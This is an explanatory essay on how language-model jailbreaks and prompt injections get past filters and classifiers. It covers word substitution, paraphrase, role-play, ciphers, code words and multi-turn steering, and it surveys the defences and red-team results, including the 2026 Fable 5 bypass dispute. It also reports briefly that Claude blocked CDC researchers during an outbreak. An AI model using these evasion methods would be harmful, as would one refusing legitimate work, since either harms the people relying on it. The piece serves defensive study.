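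The attack depended heavily on which words it changed. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but changing the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 68.3%. The altered texts didn't transfer well to other models. Two older classifiers still correctly judged about 85% of the long reviews that had fooled BERT. An attacker therefore gains a lot from seeing how the target responds, and a test that reuses texts made for another model can make a classifier look much safer than it is.

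Some of the substituted words weren't synonyms, however. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the changes had preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues 2.70. TextFooler had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and it is hardly a mistake for a classifier to change its verdict after such a swap. Limiting the changes strictly enough to satisfy human judges cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

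The headline figures therefore overstate how fragile these classifiers were. But the stricter standard suits film reviews better than jailbreaks, because a reader who wants the murderer's name doesn't mind clumsy grammar or a slightly wrong word as long as the chatbot gives the name.

Training on altered texts helped little. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to their training data. The retrained model classified those almost perfectly but was no harder to fool with new ones. When Jin and colleagues trained BERT on altered texts, its accuracy under attack on the short reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

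### Counting the phrasings

Suppose a reader writes to the publisher's chatbot, "Tell me the name of the killer in the book's last chapter." The sentence has six content words: tell, name, killer, book, last and chapter. If each has four usable alternatives, the reader has five choices in each of six places:

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5^6 = 15,625 phrasings

A list that covers 99% of these phrasings still misses about 156. Someone who picks phrasings at random has a 1% chance of getting past the filter on each try, and about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. A seventh content word would raise the total to 78,125 phrasings and the number missed to 781.

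This count includes some combinations that would be nonsense or would ask for something else, but it is still far too low because it leaves out changes of word order and tense, and every story that might contain the question.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave a typical film review about 10^31 possible versions. No program could check them all, so the researchers calculated ranges instead. For each word, they worked out the range of numbers that the permitted substitutes could feed into the model, and then the range of every later calculation, up to the final score. If every score in the final range gives the right verdict, no combination of permitted substitutes can change it.

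For a simple filter, this takes only a few sums. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores at least 5, and each of the reader's six content words adds 1 to 3 points, whichever alternative the reader picks. The lowest possible total is 6, so the filter blocks all 15,625 phrasings.

Jia and colleagues also trained their models to keep these ranges on the right side. Their best model classified 75.0% of reviews correctly under attack, and they could guarantee the right answer for 74.2%. The same kind of model scored about 8% with ordinary training and 35% when the researchers added randomly altered reviews to its training data. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. A simpler method, treating all linked synonyms as one word, would have put "good" and "bad" in the same group, along with some 19,000 other words, because chains of near-synonyms connect them.

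*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) used another method and reported guarantees for 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. According to the paper, the earlier method does not work for BERT because the ranges widen with every layer until they are too loose to prove anything.

These guarantees hold, but only against the substitutions the researchers allowed. They don't cover the question about who leaves in a police car on the final page, because replacing words one for one can't turn the original question into that one.

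### When the model understands more than its filter

A filter in front of a chatbot leaves a gap wherever the chatbot understands a phrasing that the filter doesn't recognise. Suppose the publisher's chatbot understands 15,000 of the 15,625 phrasings, and the filter recognises 14,500 of those. The other 500 get past the filter to a chatbot that understands them. If the publisher then installs a better model that understands all 15,625 but keeps the old filter, the gap grows from 500 to 1,125.

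The chatbot's own safety training may still make it refuse many of these, but it will probably answer some. Because of this problem, Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But operators have a reason to use a simpler filter, since it has to run on every message and a small one adds little cost or delay.

### What four kinds of filter miss

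The simplest defence is a word list, which blocks any message that contains a listed word. A list that includes "murderer" won't block a message that says "culprit" instead. Some of the rhymed requests that Sorokoletova and colleagues tested may have succeeded partly because they left out listed words. A list also blocks harmless questions, such as who played the murderer in the film of the author's previous book.

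A filter for improbable text instead looks for strings that no ordinary writer would produce. A language model estimates how likely each token is after the ones before it, and the filter calculates

average surprise = −(sum of ln p for every token) ÷ number of tokens

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average surprise is about 1.7. If each had a probability of 0.001, as in a nonsense string, the average would be about 6.9. A filter with a limit of 4 would pass the first text and block the second.

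Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this filter on the nonsense strings that search programs were then finding, and it caught nearly all of them. It let through all the plainly worded harmful requests in the same test, because the researchers had set the limit just high enough to pass those and left the model to refuse them.

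A fluent story also gets past this filter because each word follows naturally from the last. The detective's bedtime confession looks as probable as any other page of fiction. The filter is no better at catching a question in the past tense or an injected instruction that reads like office email.

The filter also blocks some honest messages. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, describes the method as appealing because legitimate messages are rarely improbable. But in tests by Jain and colleagues, the filter blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time blocked about 9%. They considered it untenable to lose one honest message in ten.

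Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the filter by setting the search program to find strings that were both effective and probable. Most of the resulting strings passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the ten-token version, and weighting probability more heavily made the attack useless. This result was encouraging in 2023, but it is much less so now that attackers can have a language model write the attack, since that text is fluent from the start.

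A paraphrasing defence uses a second model to rewrite each message, rather than block it, before the chatbot receives it. This tends to break nonsense strings, which usually work only if they arrive exactly as the attacker wrote them. Rewriting is meant to preserve a request in ordinary language, but it can still help if it states the request more plainly. It might turn the rhyme about muddy gloves into "Who is the murderer?", which the publisher's chatbot refuses to answer.

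The neutral rewriting that Panda and Rai tested brought HarmBench requests back to roughly the success rate of the plain versions. It worked considerably better on JailbreakHub prompts, where the average success rate across the 16 models was 32.1% for the originals, 48.7% for the emotional versions and 5.7% after neutral rewriting. Perhaps some of the originals already contained wording that helped them succeed, and the rewriter removed it. The rewriter may also have toned down the requests themselves, which would be a less interesting explanation for the drop.

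Rewriting can damage honest messages too. For example, a chatbot can't comment on a poem's rhythm if it receives only a prose summary of the poem. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting only the messages that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it.

The last kind is a small classifier trained on known attacks and harmless messages. It can learn combinations of features that no one would think to put on a list, but it may also rely on single words, much as a word list does. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that guard models from Protect AI and Meta both flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore", a word common in prompt injections. They might also flag a reader's question about whether to ignore the prologue.

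*CAPTURE* (2025) also found that guard models often rely on keywords, and built harmless test messages around such trigger words in six subject areas. A model that relies on the word "ignore" can flag harmless messages that contain it, and is also likely to miss an injection without it. More varied training data should reduce this reliance, and some developers now train classifiers on large synthetic datasets for this reason.

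### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most researchers had tested such defences on a fixed collection of old attacks. This static testing shows whether a defence stops those attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, looks at the result and tries again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

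| Defence | How it works | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
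| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Small classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 94% |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

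The researchers used different tests and attacks for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. For example, the four detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while MELON's 95% was measured on Llama 3.3 70B.

All the automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result, and kept the best attempts to revise. In one method, the attacking model learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised earlier attempts using the target's responses and a second model's marks out of ten, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also used the older search for strings against RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes score highly without achieving anything.

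The attacks that worked were often ordinary. RPO, a defence tuned on known jailbreaks, failed against a request for a document in a spy thriller. Successful injections often imitated system instructions or presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task. Many of those that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously hostile, so, as with EchoLeak, a stricter detector would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

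The two defences that relied on a secret did no better. Against Data Sentinel, the attack redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, and the target then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON's second run uses a hidden request that attackers supposedly can't anticipate. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time once the researchers gave it a description of the design.

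MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of how much results depend on the test. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on a static benchmark. The rate was 32% for the replayed LLMail-Inject emails and 96% here. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the search had many tries at each one.

The next table compares defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static test used one standard injection template.

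| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON looked perfect in the static test. PIGuard gave some protection against the adaptive attack, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks, even though its developers had designed it to avoid false alarms. Nasr and colleagues write that all the detectors they tested made the system substantially less useful. PromptGuard was an exception with Gemini, but it did very little to stop attacks.

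Static tests also can't show whether a defence works if the attack already fails without one. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the standard template never worked, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even a useless defence would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate against that template. With Spotlighting, the adaptive search's success rate fell to 47%, so the defence may have helped on this model, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would have raised the rate again.

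They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants didn't know which defences they might face, but they could watch the agent's actions, and they beat every challenge. The search program also attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded on 69%, while people collectively succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the people, because one success by anyone counted, while the program had a single run at each scenario. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%.

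The study gave attackers generous resources because it tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service might hide. But cost was hardly an obstacle. In the Gemini scenarios where the attack eventually worked, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard.

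Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or similar designs, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. The twelve defences they tested all failed to recognise attacks, which these designs don't have to do.

### Why defenders still use them

Even Nasr and colleagues see a use for detectors, because many attackers are careless. Suppose 1,000 readers paste a famous jailbreak into the publisher's chatbot, ten others write their own, and every prompt would work without a filter. A filter that catches 99% of the pasted prompts and none of the original ones reduces successful attacks from 1,010 to 20.

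How useful the filter is depends on the harm. If each successful attack costs the operator a refund, the filter has prevented 98% of the losses. It helps much less if the harm is a leaked secret, because any one of the 20 readers can post the murderer's name online.

A filter can also make attacks take more work. Jain and colleagues argue that this is useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. Lowd and Meek make a similar point about spam. It is worth sending 100,000 test messages to reach ten million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By the same reasoning, a filter that one small company built for itself is a less attractive target than a guard model that thousands of companies use.

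In the contest, MELON appears to have made some models harder to attack. In the single scenario tested, the share of entries that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. For GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Against five of the six models, entrants succeeded more often when PromptGuard was in place. This is probably because different people made the attempts, or because they had learned from earlier ones, rather than because the filter helped them.

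Blocked messages can also alert the publisher to a possible attack. A reader trying the 15,625 phrasings at random would trigger the 99% filter about 99 times before getting one through. If the publisher closed the account at the fifth flag, the reader would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding before then. The reader could open another account, but a run of similar messages from new accounts is also suspicious. Jain and colleagues likewise suggest using improbable prompts to help identify malicious users, instead of simply discarding the prompts.

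This works only if the attacker has to practise on the operator's own system, but anyone can download some of the small guard models and test phrasings against them privately. Automatic bans would also catch honest people, such as members of a crime-fiction book club who often mention murderers, so a person should review the flagged messages before closing an account.

Even a cheap filter needs maintenance. GAO notes that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, while developers' incentives mainly favour better performance. People who maintain a word list or a small classifier do much the same work as those who maintained spam filters in 2005. They collect new attacks, retrain the filter, and check how many honest messages the new version blocks.

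## Classifiers trained on reworded requests, and deployed systems in 2026

A small classifier trained on known attacks tends to learn their vocabulary. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by training larger classifiers on the same content in many wordings, and by having them check the model's answers as well as users' requests.

### Written rules and two checks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they limit refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's shorter account on its website, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The publisher of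 the detective novel might allow questions about the setting and the author, and forbid anything that identifies the murderer.

A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The harmless examples go through similar changes, so an odd style alone is a poor clue to whether a text is harmful, and the classifier is more likely to learn to judge texts by their content. When Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of rewording to the training data, the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms, as would be expected from mismatched generalisation.

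The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system stopped the answer.

Checking the output helps against disguised requests because usually only the request is disguised. A user can ask for harmful information in verse, in the past tense or through a fictional character, but a useful answer still has to contain that information. The output classifier can detect it without having to interpret the request. Attackers can respond by having the model disguise its answer too, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code.

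The output classifier also has to stop a response as soon as it flags it. One tester seemed to have beaten the whole system, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, which is enough to reveal a short answer.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty programme that invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

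None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. When the researchers required similar detail, no report met this standard on more than five questions, and no person met it on more than six across all their reports.

Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that works on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without training needs help with nearly every step of a long process. If a process had ten steps, and an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be

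0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. Neither assumption is very realistic, because a method that works on one question will often work on a similar one, and an attacker may already know some of the steps. The argument is stronger for a complicated weapon than for harms that need only one answer, where Willison's objection seems right to me.

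The most successful testers mostly rephrased the questions to sound innocent or elicited very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness justified. This conclusion favours them as developers, but they have good evidence for it. When they sent a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. Many testers had apparently changed the question so much that even this model didn't give a harmful answer. The rate fell to about 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

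However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The often-quoted low figures for extra refusals and computing come from a later version, built on a smaller model and aimed at chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. The later version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also needed 23.7% more computing. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

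### The public demonstration

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and roughly 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

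The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones. Role-play and keyword replacement still worked against classifiers trained on many kinds of rewording, but only after a large group had tried for thousands of hours.

The bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in a comparable number of hours. One likely reason is that its prototype was much stricter. Participants in the demonstration also learned almost immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while most bounty hunters could resubmit only once. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice, and that it could normally investigate suspicious users and update its classifiers during an attack. It left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration.

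### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in terms that looked innocent to a classifier that checked the answer without the question.

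If a reader and the publisher's chatbot have agreed to call the butler "the kettle", an output classifier that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking "It was the kettle". The new design replaces the input check with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the preceding conversation and so has the information needed to interpret "kettle".

Such disguises can also make the model less capable, as the earlier research on the jailbreak tax suggests. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this general kind and to 49% under another. The large difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce the model's ability less.

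The exchange classifier needed more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already done most of the computing.

A probe that reacted to every alarming word would have the same problem as a word list. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on an average over 16 tokens:

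smoothed score = sum of the last 16 token scores ÷ 16

Suppose positive scores suggest harm, and one word in a question about crime fiction scores 8 while the other fifteen tokens score −2. The average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16, or about −1.4, so the single word doesn't trigger an alarm. When the probe does pass an exchange on, the system combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

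This worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier made more independent mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The costs are relative to the first design.

| Design | Computing cost | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
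|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are impressive, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, removes much of the practical objection to the 2025 system. The evidence that the final design is also the most robust is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If they occurred independently, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the exchange classifier's rate, the figure is 48%, so these results can't show which of the two later designs is more robust. The company also changed the test questions and payments between some rounds.

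Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found four against the first design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The bounty programme for the two-stage design also found none, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools, which Anthropic says government testers have also built. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore only modest evidence that none exists.

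### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute saw a similar improvement over two years of tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on one leading system. On another, released six months later, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would take much longer.

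The comparison covers only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, so it doesn't show how fast the whole industry is improving. It also measures the time needed to find a jailbreak, not to use one. If an expert posts a working method online, the next person may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it. The institute credits the progress partly to finding and fixing such methods quickly.

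Protection is also very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that getting past the safeguards takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have built some of their classifiers for only a few subjects, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. Models with downloadable weights are harder to protect because whoever runs one can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the training to refuse.

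More capable models were not reliably safer. In one of its joint contests with Gray Swan, the institute found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into defences.

### Reasoning about the rules first

The measures that the UK AI Security Institute credits include deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that changes the model itself. In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the safety rules from examples. Deliberative alignment also teaches it the text of the rules and trains it to work out which ones apply before it answers.

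In principle, this should help with rewording. The publisher's chatbot may never have seen a question about muddy gloves by a greenhouse. But if it works out whose gloves they are, and then recalls a rule against identifying the murderer in any form, it has a reason to refuse however the question is worded.

Reasoning helps only if the model identifies the harm and then acts on it, which OpenAI's o1 models often failed to do when requests were reworded in the past tense. It also doesn't expose false claims about the user's purpose, because a model can apply its rule correctly while believing a user who falsely claims to be a novelist.

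It is hard to say how much deliberative alignment contributed to the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, because developers introduced it alongside classifiers and faster repairs. Anthropic's 2026 system cards suggest that safeguards still depend heavily on separate classifiers, at least in cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, which hand cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In its June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the model's own judgement to withhold Mythos 5's additional capabilities.

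The later card for version 5.1 describes much the same arrangement. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. These classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Mythos 5.1 itself had mixed results on the standard safety evaluations compared with Mythos 5.

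### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and people soon claimed to have jailbroken it. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said that prompts involving several agents had got past the model's safeguards, and published its supposed system prompt. Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. It did not confirm that the system prompt was genuine. The jailbreak claim remains unsettled without an independent test.

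A second report led the US government to order Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known security flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass.

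Anthropic also defended the safeguards in the statement, saying that government testers, private organisations and its own staff had attacked them for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that perfect resistance was probably not possible for any current model.

The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon. They got Fable 5 to identify security flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The exploit is more serious than anything in Anthropic's first description, though the company maintained that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most advanced models.

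The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

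The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique. Anthropic admitted that with the repair, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the work many of Fable's customers pay for.

Much of the disagreement was about how serious the jailbreak was, not whether it worked. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A government that had seen a working exploit might reasonably have scored it higher, but a shared scale would at least show where the two sides differed.

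### Five turns

In tests reported in July 2026, Cisco's researchers used conversations instead of single prompts. They got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

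The five turns and the seven hours of expert work on the same subject measure different things. The UK institute counted the time to find a method that works across many requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of an unguarded model. Cisco measured how often a conversation elicited information, and some of that information may have been much less useful. The 88% is also the highest rate, so it doesn't represent all the models. Still, the result is another reason to test whole conversations.

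Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter safeguards would not have been a simple answer, because the same model that was too permissive with Cisco's testers was also too restrictive with people trying to stop a disease.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

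In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios for a physical attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that they got a usable plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

In every test, the platform's safeguards responded to the investigators' prompts by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators then got round these measures with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans feasible. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

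This test is more realistic than most of those above in one respect, because the investigators used the same products as the public and had to deal with account suspensions as well as refusals. It also checked whether the answers would work, which a judge model can't do reliably.

But the test was small. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. If every such test had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5^4), so the result is decent evidence that a persistent tester will usually get past the safeguards. It can't show which company's safeguards are better. Because the techniques are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether role-play or a story played any part.

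The result is consistent with the progress on biological weapons, because neither scenario involved one and the UK institute had found much weaker protection in other subjects. A classifier trained on rules about chemical and biological weapons isn't trained to flag other kinds of attack, however plainly the user describes them.

All four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, keep expanding their safeguards and use several layers of protection. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO has not published a retest of the updated systems. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country.
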